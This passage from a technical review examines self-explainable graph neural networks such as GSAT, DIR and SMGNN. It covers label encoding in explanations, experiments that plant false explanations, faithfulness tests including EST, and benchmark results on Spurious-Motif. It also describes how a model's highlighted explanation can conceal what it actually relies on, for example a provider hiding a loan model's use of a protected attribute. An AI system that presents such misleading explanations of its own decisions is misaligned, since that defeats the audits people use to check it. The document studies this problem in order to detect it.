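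They illustrate it with an artificial dataset called RBGV, after the colours red, blue, green and violet. Each graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then show the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The predictor maps violet to positive and green to negative, and is always right, even though the explanation contains no red or blue nodes.

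Swapping green and violet in both networks gives a second model with the same loss and predictions. Retraining the model could therefore make violet the explanation for the opposite label.

A second theorem drops the requirement that the anchors be single nodes present in every graph. It assumes instead that a collection of subgraphs can be divided among the labels so that every graph contains at least one subgraph assigned to its own label. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the true pattern, a selector that shows them has a loss no higher than that of a selector that shows the true pattern. In a dataset of molecules, common groups of atoms that have no effect on the property in question could meet this condition.

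### Whether random draws prevent encoding

In the proof for GSAT, the selector gives the correct anchor a keep probability of 1 and every other node a keep probability of r. The predictor compares the two anchors' probabilities and outputs the label of the anchor with the higher one. The proof treats the probabilities as fixed weights available to the predictor. This matches a forward pass that uses the probabilities directly, but GSAT draws random weights during training.

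With true coin flips, the other anchor also appears with probability r. At r = 0.7, the predictor sees both anchors in 70% of draws and has to guess. With two equally common labels, it would be right in 65% of draws and receive only 0.3 bits about the label.

GSAT's soft weights weaken this protection. A node with p = 1 always has a weight of exactly 1, while a node with p = 0.7 has a lower weight, so comparing the two always identifies the label. A real selector's sigmoid only approaches 1, but the comparison still usually works. By the soft-weight formula, an anchor with p = 0.99 has a higher weight than the p = 0.7 node in 93% of draws, and one with p = 0.999 does in 99%, at any temperature.

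Encoding would still be possible with true coin flips. The theorem considers only keep probabilities of r and 1, but GSAT's selector can also push the wrong anchor's probability towards 0. At r = 0.7, always showing one anchor and always hiding the other adds 0.36 + 1.20 = 1.56 nats to the penalty before weighting, and conveys the label perfectly. Always showing a true pattern of five nodes adds 1.78 nats. Random draws therefore raise the penalty for encoding, but it can still be smaller than the penalty for showing the true pattern.

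Without the restriction to r and 1, a selector can signal the label with no visible explanation. If the weights are fixed, it can do so by raising one anchor from 0.70 to 0.71, at a penalty of about 0.0002 nats.

### Planting a false explanation

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether real networks can learn such codes. They chose a false explanation for each label and trained the models with two losses, one for predicting the correct label and one for giving the chosen nodes a score of 1 and all others 0. They turned off the models' usual penalties to keep them from interfering. The experiment shows that the networks can learn to encode labels when trained to do so, but not that GSAT's own objective leads them to do it.

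Besides GSAT and DIR, the tests included SMGNN, which penalises the average score and pushes individual scores towards 0 or 1. In RBGV, the planted explanation was the green or violet node. In MNIST digits represented as graphs of image patches, it was a pair of background patches whose position depended on the digit. In Mutag's molecules, it was all the hydrogen atoms for one label and all the carbon atoms for the other. In SST2P, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, it was a comma or a full stop, and every text contained one of each.

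Each cell below gives accuracy after ordinary training, accuracy after the attack, and the F1 score, which is 100% when the model highlights exactly the planted nodes.

| Dataset | GSAT (%) | DIR (%) | SMGNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 100.0 / 99.1 / 99.7 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 99.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 99.6 |
| MNIST patches | 94.7 / 93.8 / 93.6 | 41.8 / 94.7 / 96.3 | 89.9 / 95.3 / 94.9 |
| Mutag | 80.6 / 79.6 / 95.0 | 76.1 / 77.5 / 92.6 | 79.2 / 78.2 / 94.9 |
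| SST2P | 84.0 / 82.6 / 97.2 | 84.3 / 82.3 / 95.8 | 83.1 / 82.8 / 59.2 |

On Mutag, the attacked GSAT lost one percentage point of accuracy while highlighting the planted atoms almost perfectly. The only low F1 score came from SMGNN on SST2P, whose test texts differ in distribution from the training texts. SMGNN's F1 score was 96.5% on validation texts from the training distribution. DIR's accuracy on the digits more than doubled, probably because passing a code was easier than classifying a digit from a selected fragment.

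A false explanation can also look correct. In another experiment, the digit images had two corner patches whose colour matched the label, and the models learned to highlight the digit alone. GSAT's explanations matched the digit with an F1 of 99.1%. But when Azzolin and colleagues swapped the colours for those of another digit, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model relied heavily on the colours, which its explanations left out. A provider could hide a loan or hiring model's use of a protected attribute in the same way.

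### How often faithfulness tests reject false explanations

Most faithfulness tests change part of the input and check whether the prediction changes. A sufficiency test alters the part outside the explanation and rejects the explanation if the prediction changes. A necessity test alters the explanation itself and rejects it if the prediction stays the same. Azzolin and colleagues applied eight tests to the attacked models, with up to 50 changes per graph. The table shows the share of GSAT's false explanations that each test rejected, so higher is better. A dash means the explanation had no edges to remove.

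| Test | What it changes | RBGV (%) | MNIST patches (%) | Mutag (%) | SST2P (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes everything outside the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| RFid− | Removes random edges outside it | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Suf | Replaces the rest with that of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| Fid+ | Removes the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| RFid+ | Removes random edges inside it | – | 61 | 61 | – |
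| Nec | Removes a fixed number of edges inside it | – | 44 | 53 | – |
| CF | Replaces the relevance scores with random ones | 50 | 95 | 68 | 37 |
| EST | Removes random nodes and edges outside it | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Testing for necessity fails here because the predictor gets all its information about the label from the green and violet nodes. Removing them disrupts the prediction, however misleading they are as an explanation. Tests that remove only edges also fail on RBGV, where the label depends on the number of nodes.

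EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is the new metric. For a graph G and an explanation S, it measures the largest change in the model's output f over all graphs G′ that contain S and are themselves contained in G:

EST(S, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), where S ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

and d is a measure of the distance between two outputs. If no removal outside S changes the prediction, S is sufficient in a strong sense.

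Some other tests matched EST at rejecting false explanations on certain datasets, but two of them, Suf and CF, also rejected good ones. As a control, Azzolin and colleagues trained models on RBGV and the digits to highlight everything needed for the prediction. Suf rejected 35% to 93% of these sufficient explanations, CF rejected 7% to 93%, and EST rejected 1% to 7%.

EST still missed half the false explanations on RBGV. There are too many subgraphs to check them all, so the published algorithm samples 50, keeping each node outside the explanation with probability one half. If the model counts perfectly and the graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, 50 samples reveal a false explanation about three times in four, because about 3% of random halves have no blue majority. With 80 blue nodes and 20 red ones, they almost never do. Raising the number of samples to 1,000 increased the rejection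 rate to about 65%. Also testing the explanation on its own would improve the method with little extra computation, since a violet node without any blue ones should produce a negative prediction.

EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the model misclassifies a partly deleted graph. Its designers accept these errors in order to miss fewer unfaithful explanations. EST also doesn't detect surplus elements, so an explanation that includes the whole graph always passes.

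### Encoding without an attack

Label encoding can also arise in ordinary training. Azzolin and colleagues trained the three models with their usual objectives and chose settings that favour small explanations. The table omits DIR on the digits and on Mutag, where it failed to learn the task.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
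| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | One red or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | Green and violet nodes |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes |
| MNIST patches | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit |
| MNIST patches | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
| Mutag | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Single atoms |
| Mutag | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | Single atoms |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole text |
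| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |

The descriptions come from example runs, so other runs of the same model may differ. The clearest codes there, made of coloured anchors or background patches, come from DIR and SMGNN. GSAT's failures are less extreme, possibly because its noise makes a code harder to transmit, but the experiment did not isolate that effect. The theorem does not cover DIR because DIR keeps a fixed share of each graph. On RBGV that share was 1%, which is too few nodes to show which colour has the majority, so DIR could do little except encode the label.

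### Minimal but unfaithful

GSAT's explanations on RBGV have a different problem. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues illustrate, GSAT highlights roughly one blue node for a positive graph and one red node for a negative graph. The colour is relevant, but nearly every graph contains both colours, and the model has to count all the red and blue nodes.

Such an explanation is minimal in a sense that Azzolin and co-authors studied in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. It is the smallest subgraph that produces the same predicted label as the whole graph. A single blue node is enough, because one is more than zero. The definition only requires the subgraph to produce that label on its own, so the label could change if some of the other nodes were added back.

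A prime implicant explanation is stricter. The prediction must stay the same whichever of the other nodes are present, and removing any element from the explanation must break this guarantee. For a graph with 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones, a minimal explanation has one blue node, while a prime implicant explanation has 21, enough to outnumber all the red nodes. When the label depends on whether a particular subgraph is present, as in Spurious-Motif, the two kinds of explanation are the same.

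Azzolin and colleagues prove that EST, when it checks every subgraph, accepts all prime implicant explanations and rejects any minimal explanation that is not a prime implicant. In the illustrated GSAT run, EST with a limited number of draws rejected 58.7% of explanations, compared with 0.9% for Fid− and none for RFid−. Prime implicant explanations still don't fully describe the model. The 21 blue nodes guarantee the prediction, but they do not show that the model also counted the red ones.

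The information bottleneck does not require this guarantee. If the selector shows a blue node only when blue has the majority, that single node carries the full 1 bit about the label and nothing else about the graph. It is sufficient and minimal by the bottleneck's definition, but only because the selector's choice of colour reveals which colour has the majority.

### Correlations that the selector creates

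The theorems describe optimal selectors, whereas Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, examine how a code can develop during training, even when the data contain no spurious patterns. Suppose every review contains a full stop and a comma, and half the reviews are positive. Neither mark predicts the label. If an early version of the selector happens to pick the full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, the predictor learns to associate the full stop with a positive label. Training then pushes the selector to pick the full stop more often in positive reviews, which strengthens the association.

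In their notation, for a trivial pattern T and a selector g, P(Y|T) = P(Y), but P(Y|T, g) can differ from P(Y). They show an admittedly hand-picked case in which a standard model predicted a positive rating for a beer's appearance from a full stop alone.

Their main experiment is less convincing. They trained a selector to keep 10% of each beer review, without rewarding selections that helped prediction, then trained a predictor on these fragments. It was about 95% accurate on the training reviews, nearly matching a predictor trained on the full text. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor relied on trivial patterns. But that predictor performed poorly on validation reviews, so it had probably memorised its training fragments. A selector with no information about the labels cannot encode them in a way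 that works on new reviews. The 58% may also understate the evidence in the fragments, because the full-text predictor was not trained on fragments. The experiment does show that a predictor can fit meaningless selections so well that its training loss does little to improve the selector.

Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which selects parts of the input that make the predictor output a wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can pick the full stop in a negative review. The predictor then learns to assign equal probabilities to all labels when given the attacker's selections. If the predictor relies on a word such as "delicious" instead, the attacker can rarely use that word, since few negative reviews contain it. Liu and colleagues report better results than recent selection methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

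The remedy works only if real evidence for a label rarely appears in inputs with other labels. Azzolin and colleagues object that this may not hold for graphs. A negative RBGV graph can contain any number of blue nodes as long as it has at least as many red ones. The attacker could select the blue nodes in such a graph, and the predictor would learn to ignore relevant evidence.

### Other defences and their costs

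Training the predictor on random selections, as REAL-X does, is harder to justify for graphs. Azzolin and colleagues point out that removing random nodes from an RBGV graph can reverse its majority, so the predictor would train on graphs with the wrong label. A predictor that outputs probabilities could treat this as uncertainty, but it would need many more examples to learn how likely each label is for each fragment.

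An older defence is to train another predictor on the discarded part of the input and penalise the selector if that predictor succeeds. A selector that shows only a comma is then penalised, because it has discarded all the real evidence. But this defence makes explanations longer, and on data with spurious patterns it has the same drawback as comprehensiveness.

Sharing one encoder between the selector and predictor adds no extra network, and some work on text presents it as a way to avoid trivial selections, but the attack worked on GSAT, which already shares its encoder. Training the selector on explanations marked by people requires expensive annotation, and the experiment with coloured corners shows that a model can match those explanations while basing its predictions on something else. Another option is to train an ordinary model on whole inputs, then train the selector to explain that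 model's predictions. The selector cannot change this target by inventing a code, but the explanation is then largely post hoc, which loses the main advantage of building it into the model.

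## Experiments with planted patterns

Azzolin and colleagues planted false explanations in models. Benchmark datasets instead contain a planted true pattern, so researchers know which edges determine each label and can check whether a model ranks those edges highest. Spurious-Motif also contains a planted misleading background, so researchers can test directly whether the information bottleneck removes it.

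### Benchmarks with a known answer

BA-2Motifs is among the easiest of these datasets. Each graph is a random network with a house or cycle attached. The house or cycle determines the label, and the random network has no planted link to the label. Miao and colleagues report an explanation AUC of 98.7% for GSAT on this dataset, so it is hard to use it to tell good methods apart.

*TopInG* uses a newer dataset, BA-HouseOrGrid, in which a graph has label 1 if it contains a house or a grid and 0 if it contains neither. The two patterns share a label, which the GSAT theorem does not allow, and a graph with label 0 has no pattern to highlight.

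Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built two sets of 750 graphs, one with triangles as the motif and one with pentagons. Half the graphs in each set contain the motif. They made the other half by generating graphs with motifs and then deleting one random edge from each motif. As a result, a model can use little besides the motif to tell the two classes apart.

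Unlike these datasets, Spurious-Motif contains a deliberately misleading pattern. Researchers usually train on it with b, the share of graphs whose background matches the motif, set to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At b = 1/3, the background would have no link to the motif. This is the case in the test set, where a model that uses only backgrounds is right a third of the time.

### DIR

Wu and colleagues introduced Spurious-Motif together with DIR ("discovering invariant rationale"), the method that joins selected parts to backgrounds from other graphs. If R_s is the prediction loss with substituted background s, DIR minimises

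average of R_s + λ × variance of R_s,

where λ sets the weight of the variance. When the selected part is the motif, a good predictor has the same low loss with every background, so the variance is zero.

But the variance is also zero if the selector picks the backgrounds and the predictor ignores whatever DIR attaches to them. The average loss is higher in that case, because at b = 0.9 one background in ten points to the wrong label, but the variance term doesn't push the selector away from the backgrounds. DIR's scores in Miao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this weakness. Its explanation AUC was about 78% at b = 0.5 and b = 0.7 but only 49% at b = 0.9, no better than a random ranking.

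### GSAT's scores

The table gives Miao and colleagues' results in percent. GIN and PNA are the two types of graph network introduced earlier. The post hoc methods GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask here explain a GIN classifier. "Fine-tuned" means that GSAT started from the weights of an ordinary classifier instead of random ones.

| Method | AUC, b = 0.5 | AUC, b = 0.7 | AUC, b = 0.9 | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | Accuracy, b = 0.7 | Accuracy, b = 0.9 |
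|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN alone | – | – | – | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 62.6 | 62.3 | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| PGExplainer | 69.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 | – | – | – |
| GraphMask | 72.1 | 73.1 | 66.7 | – | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues' deterministic selector | 57.3 | 62.9 | 47.3 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| DIR | 78.2 | 77.7 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| GSAT with GIN | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
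| GSAT with GIN, fine-tuned | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| PNA alone | – | – | – | 68.2 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| GSAT with PNA | 83.3 | 86.9 | 88.7 | 68.7 | 64.4 | 57.0 |
| GSAT with PNA, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 61.5 |

When GSAT uses GIN and is trained from scratch, its explanations are about as good as those of its best competitor. It leads DIR by 0.3 points at b = 0.5, trails DIR at b = 0.7 and is level with PGExplainer at b = 0.9. GSAT leads clearly only when it is fine-tuned or uses PNA, and no competing explanation method in the comparison uses PNA. Miao and colleagues say that post hoc methods tend to overfit with PNA, but do not report the scores.

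In a graph with 30 background edges, an AUC of 72% means that a motif edge ranks below about eight of them on average, compared with three or four at an AUC of 88.7%.

A second comparison is more favourable to GSAT. Miao and colleagues trained it with the same type of network that Wu and colleagues used for DIR, and compared the results with those published for DIR. They measured precision at 5, the share of the five top-ranked edges that belong to the motif. At b = 0.9 it was 0.42 for GSAT, 0.19 for DIR and 0.07 for GNNExplainer. Accuracy was 53.1% for GSAT, 39.9% for DIR and 33.6% for ordinary training. Two general methods for learning stable patterns, IRM and V-REx, reached about 35%. This comparison is the best evidence for GSAT on these graphs, although on average about three of its top five edges lie outside the motif.

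### Good rankings with poor accuracy

Miao and colleagues take such gains in accuracy as support for their theorem that GSAT removes spurious patterns, but the absolute accuracies suggest that most of the spurious pattern is still there. Suppose a model recognises the motif in a share q of the test graphs and follows the background in the rest, where it is right a third of the time. Its accuracy is then q + (1 − q)/3. GSAT with GIN has an accuracy of 44.2% at b = 0.9, so q is about 0.16, compared with about 0.08 for plain GIN. These shares are only a rough guide, because real models can also fail in other ways, such as confusing two motifs. But the motifs are learnable, since a model trained without the spurious link reached 88.7% in the CIGA experiments, which used a slightly different version of the dataset.

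Adding GSAT to PNA, which produces no explanation on its own, lowers accuracy on the test graphs from 61.4% to 57.0% at b = 0.9. If GSAT had removed the background from what the predictor uses, accuracy should have gone up. Fine-tuning brings accuracy back to 61.5%, about the same as plain PNA.

Explanation AUC and accuracy also move in opposite directions. At b = 0.9, fine-tuning GSAT with GIN raises the AUC from 72.0% to 83.6% but lowers accuracy from 44.2% to 39.7%. The deterministic selector of Yu and colleagues has the highest accuracy of the GIN models at this setting, but its explanations are no better than chance.

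Part of the reason is that AUC depends only on the order of the edges. If every motif edge had a keep probability of 0.71 and every background edge 0.70, the AUC would be 100%, yet the predictor would still receive most of the background. The redundancy described earlier may also contribute, because it leaves a Ladder's edges with keep probabilities near 0.7 even if the predictor relies on them. A motif is small, so losing one edge may make it unrecognisable. GSAT could therefore rank the motif's edges highest even when its predictor relies mainly on the background. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody seems to have tested it.

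A related problem is that a higher AUC for a post hoc method may not mean a better explanation. PGExplainer's AUC of 72.3% at b = 0.9 comes from explaining GIN classifiers that are right on only 38.6% of the test graphs. These classifiers evidently make little use of the motif, so a faithful explanation should mostly highlight the background and have a low AUC. GNNExplainer's 58.9% could therefore mean that it is a worse method or a more faithful one.

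The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the theorem makes. GSAT often ranks the edges that determine the label above the others, but its predictions still depend heavily on the spurious pattern.

### Removing the noise and the penalty

Miao and colleagues also trained versions of GSAT without the compression term, without the random draws, and without either. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over ten runs with GIN. The full model's scores at b = 0.5 differ by about a point from those in the main comparison.

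| Measure (%) | Version | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation AUC | Full GSAT | 79.8 ± 4.0 | 74.1 ± 5.3 | 72.0 ± 4.4 |
| Explanation AUC | No compression term | 66.0 ± 11.0 | 65.9 ± 3.3 | 66.3 ± 6.8 |
| Explanation AUC | No randomness | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 55.8 ± 2.8 | 55.3 ± 7.5 |
| Explanation AUC | Neither | 63.4 ± 12.3 | 60.6 ± 10.1 | 66.2 ± 7.8 |
| Accuracy | Full GSAT | 51.9 ± 5.5 | 49.1 ± 3.3 | 44.2 ± 5.6 |
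| Accuracy | No compression term | 46.0 ± 8.4 | 49.7 ± 7.0 | 49.8 ± 5.5 |
| Accuracy | No randomness | 40.3 ± 2.8 | 41.9 ± 3.7 | 38.0 ± 2.6 |
| Accuracy | Neither | 43.4 ± 8.1 | 45.9 ± 9.5 | 42.3 ± 9.8 |

Miao and colleagues emphasise that removing the randomness does the most damage. The averages show this at every b, but at b = 0.5 the gap between removing the randomness and removing the compression term is only about 1.6 standard errors. The gap is much clearer at b = 0.7 and b = 0.9.

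The AUC results also show that noise helps little without the penalty. Compared with a model that has neither, adding noise alone raises the AUC by 2.6, 5.3 and 0.1 points at the three values of b. Adding the penalty alone lowers it by 3.7, 4.8 and 10.9 points, and adding both raises it by 16.4, 13.5 and 5.8 points. The theory predicts this pattern because the penalty blocks no information without noise, and the selector can switch the noise off when there is no penalty by raising every useful edge's keep probability to 1.

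The accuracy results fit the theory less well. The compression term is supposed to exclude the background, so removing the term should hurt accuracy most when the background is most misleading. But at b = 0.9, accuracy rises from 44.2% to 49.8% without the term. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though chance can't be ruled out. At b = 0.7, the two versions are equally accurate.

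With PNA, the four versions are closer together. At b = 0.9, the AUC is 88.7% for full GSAT, 80.5% without the compression term, 80.2% without randomness and 79.9% without either, which is ordinary attention. Ordinary attention with PNA gives better explanations on average than full GSAT with GIN, so the type of network matters about as much here as the bottleneck. The standard deviation between runs is 11 to 14 points for ordinary attention and 2 to 4 for GSAT. For someone who trains a model once and reads its explanation, GSAT's reliability may matter more than its higher average.

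Accuracy and AUC diverge again with PNA. Without randomness, GSAT's accuracy at b = 0.9 falls from 57.0% to 39.6%, close to guessing, while its AUC is still 80%. Ordinary attention has an accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 61.4% for plain PNA. So adding an attention mask to PNA lowers accuracy by about 16 points, and GSAT's noise and penalty recover about 11 of them.

### Comparison with an L1 penalty

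Many other methods keep explanations small with an L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of keep probability and so pushes every edge's keep probability towards 0. Miao and colleagues replaced the compression term with this penalty and tried λ from 0.00001 to 1. They also tried the compression term with prior keep rates r from 0.1 to 0.9. The compression term consistently did better than the L1 penalty, even when the penalty used its best λ. The compression term usually worked best with r between 0.5 and 0.9, and scores often fell or became more variable as r approached 0.

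The two findings are closely related, because at small r the compression term turns into something like an L1 penalty. For one edge it is then approximately

p ln(1/r) − H(p),

where H(p), the entropy of the keep-or-drop draw, is at most 0.69 nats. At r = 0.1 the first part adds about 2.3 nats per unit of keep probability. Both results therefore show that pulling irrelevant edges towards 0 works worse than pulling them towards a fairly high value. A likely reason is that a selector under pressure to drop edges early in training may drop parts of the motif before the predictor has learned to recognise them.

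This is good evidence for GSAT's choice of prior, but weaker evidence for penalizing information instead of elements, because GSAT's term doesn't depend on what an edge contains.

### Feeding the explanation back

If GSAT's predictor still sees too much of the background, one remedy is to apply the selector more than once. In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues run a trained GSAT selector on the whole graph, use the resulting scores as edge weights, and run the selector again on the weighted graph. They multiply the new scores by the old ones and repeat. With Z⁽ᵗ⁾ as the edge weights after pass t and F as the selector,

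Z⁽ᵗ⁾ = F(G ⊙ Z⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) · Z⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.

The name "self-reflection" comes from work on language models that review their own answers. Here it means only this repeated masking, which needs no further training.

If the selector gives a motif edge a score of 0.95 and a background edge a score of 0.70 in every pass, their weights after four passes are 0.81 and 0.24. The predictor then receives much less of the background, but the order of the edges hasn't changed, so the AUC hasn't either. Repetition can improve the AUC only if the selector changes its scores when it receives the weighted graph.

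Accuracy would therefore be expected to benefit most, but in the published figures for GIN at b = 0.9 it stays at 44% while the AUC rises from 72.0% to 80.5%. However, the 72.0% comes from the original GSAT experiments and is averaged over ten runs, whereas the 80.5% is averaged over four new runs. Cai and colleagues also report that the AUC stays fairly stable from pass to pass. If so, much of the difference must already have been present after the first pass, which is ordinary GSAT, rather than caused by the second.

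Accuracy generally rises over the first few passes and then declines, and it tends to peak later when b is higher. With PNA at b = 0.9, accuracy jumps at the fourth pass while the AUC drops. Cai and colleagues followed individual edges and found that motif edges mostly kept high scores while the scores of other edges fell quickly. When they replaced the old scores in each pass instead of multiplying by them, the gains disappeared. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from shrinking the weights of background edges, and less from reconsidering which edges matter.

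They then fine-tuned the models for two passes. They prove that some optimal solution has the same mask in every pass, so their training loss adds the average difference between masks to the usual prediction loss. It omits the compression term, and nothing else in the loss discourages the selector from giving every edge a score of 1 in every pass. That would make the masks identical and give the predictor the whole graph, including the background. Ten epochs of fine-tuning from a trained GSAT model may be too few to reach this solution.

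Fine-tuning had mixed results. With GIN, it raised the AUC to 84.4% at b = 0.5 and 84.0% at b = 0.7, but at b = 0.9 the AUC was 80.1%, slightly below the version without fine-tuning. In Cai and colleagues' own figures, GSAT's original loss gave a better AUC than the new loss at b = 0.9 with GIN (82.3%) and at all three values of b with PNA, although they write that fine-tuning with the original loss does not work well. The new loss gave PNA higher accuracy, by 3 to 6 points.

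Self-reflection can lower scores on molecular datasets, which have no planted spurious patterns. With GIN, the score on Molbace, a drug dataset, fell from 73.8% to 68.3% with repeated masking and to 61.8% with fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues regard such losses as a trade-off for robustness. They also report an increase from 77.6% to 96.9% on the HIV dataset. The best GSAT model in the original experiments had a classification AUC of 80.7% on that dataset, so the increase needs checking. A difference in how the two figures were calculated could explain it.

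### Why a second explanation differs from the first

In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call an explanation self-consistent if the model returns it unchanged when given only that explanation as input. They argue that self-consistency is closely tied to faithfulness and that one can therefore train for faithfulness directly. They found inconsistency mostly in unimportant parts of the graph. In the earlier *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked why models that differ only in their random starting point give different explanations, and blamed penalties too weak to exclude redundant edges.

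In a follow-up, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the inconsistency to how graph networks compute scores. An edge's score depends on messages from neighbouring nodes. The first explanation changes the weights of those messages, so it can change an edge's score even though the model is the same.

To explain why only some edges change, they proposed that a trained model learns a stable positive signal for some edges and a stable negative signal for others, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. They tested this on BA-2Motifs with SMGNN, the size-penalised model from the label-encoding experiments. For each edge, they compared the change in its score with the average change in its neighbours' scores. Under a weak penalty, the scores of motif edges were largely stable, while those of other edges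 tended to move with their neighbours' scores. As they strengthened the penalty, the scores of motif edges also began to move with their neighbours' scores, and at the strongest setting accuracy fell from over 95% to 81%.

These correlations reasonably support the idea that too strong a penalty makes even good explanations unstable. They don't establish that the three groups exist, because they could also arise if edges varied gradually in how much they depend on their surroundings. The accompanying theorem adds little. It states how large an explanation budget must be for the scores to stay within it with probability q, and the budget must include at least ½√(q/(1 − q)) for each context-dependent edge. At q = 0.8 this amount is 1, the maximum score for an edge, so for higher probabilities the condition is no better than assuming that every such edge gets the maximum.

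Tai and colleagues use the inconsistency to correct explanations. If an edge scores m₁ in the first pass and m₂ in the second, its new score is

max(0, (1 − η|m₁ − m₂|) m₁),

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.8 and then 0.4, while a relevant one scores 0.7 both times. With η = 1, the irrelevant edge drops to 0.48 and the relevant one stays at 0.7, which puts them in the right order. Any η above about 0.31 would do the same.

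They tested this correction, called self-denoising, on four types of model and four datasets. The datasets included BA-2Motifs and molecules labelled by whether they contain a three-membered ring or a benzene ring, where the answer is also known by definition. The AUC improved in all 16 combinations. The largest gain was 3.9 points, for a model with ordinary attention. GSAT gained between 0.1 and 1.5 points, but its AUC was mostly above 98% to begin with. The extra pass adds 4% to 6% to the computation, while averaging the explanations of five separately trained models, the remedy from the 2025 paper, adds about 400%. The two methods can be combined.

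Retraining the final classifier on the corrected explanations also improved accuracy in every case. But the uncorrected models used for comparison were not retrained, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

Spurious-Motif was not among the four datasets, and self-denoising may not help on it. The method lowers an edge's score when the model scores it inconsistently, but a model can score the background as consistently as the motif. If it has learned to predict House from a Ladder background, it may well give the Ladder's edges high scores in both passes, and the correction would leave those scores high.

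### How much progress there has been

At b = 0.9, the highest explanation AUC in these comparisons is still the 89.5% that Miao and colleagues reported in 2022 for fine-tuned GSAT with PNA. Using the same type of network, GMT-sam later reached 85.3% and fine-tuned self-reflection 81.1%. Fine-tuned GSAT with PNA also has the highest accuracy, 61.5%, but plain PNA is only 0.1 points lower. Later work has improved accuracy more with GIN, where GMT-sam reaches 55.8%, compared with 44.2% for GSAT.

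Comparisons between papers are unreliable, though. The GMT paper's scores for GSAT differ from the original ones with GIN, as they did with PNA. With GIN, the AUC at b = 0.9 was 65.3% in the GMT paper and 72.0% in the original. Differences of 7 or 8 points between two groups running the same method are as large as many of the improvements claimed in later papers. A new method's advantage means little unless the same group ran both methods with the same settings and number of runs.

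### From planted to natural patterns

Explanation AUC treats the planted motif as the correct explanation. Tai and colleagues point out that this is valid only if the model bases its decisions on the motif, and they limited their tests to datasets where earlier work had checked this. A model with 44% accuracy on Spurious-Motif would not pass such a check. The check is usually harder for natural data, because nobody knows in advance what the model should be using.

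Spurious-Motif also satisfies the assumptions of the GSAT theorem, which natural data rarely do, and its backgrounds are separate pieces of the graph. A tumour, by contrast, can take many forms, doctors sometimes mislabel it, and it may change the tissue around it, leaving no clear boundary. Success on planted graphs doesn't show how well a method would work under these conditions. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to expect a method that confuses a Ladder with a House to do better on messier data.

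Good results on one dataset also do not carry over reliably to another. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, Yu and colleagues' deterministic selector had an AUC of 91.0% on Mutag's molecules and 47.3% on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9. DIR had an AUC of 78.2% on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5 but 32.4% on handwritten digits, which means it tended to rank the background above the digit.

Knowing the true patterns gives researchers help they would not have in practice. Miao and colleagues chose GNNExplainer's settings by its explanation AUC on validation graphs, which cannot be computed without those patterns. They also found that on Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask gave good explanations in the first five to ten epochs of training and much worse ones later, even as their training loss kept falling. A researcher who didn't know the true patterns would see only the falling loss and have no reason to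 stop early.

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that needs no known pattern. They take the nodes that an explanation method considers irrelevant and train a new network with a penalty for being sensitive to them. They then measure this network's relative improvement in accuracy over an ordinary one on data from a different distribution, such as heavier molecules than those in training. If accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, the explanation method scores 10%. They reason that a true cause should keep predicting the label when other things change.

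The test can expose only spurious patterns that the change in distribution disrupts. If an irrelevant chemical group correlates with the label equally strongly in light and heavy molecules, a network guided towards that group will do just as well on the heavy ones, and the explanation that highlights it will get a good score. The designers of Spurious-Motif planted the spurious link themselves, so they knew which link to break in the test set.

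## Comparisons with passages marked by people

In ordinary text, such as a film review, researchers don't know in advance which passages are the evidence, so they ask people to mark them. They then compare the marked passages with the words or sentences that a model selects. Papers on text usually call the selected part S a rationale.

### Selecting words from beer reviews

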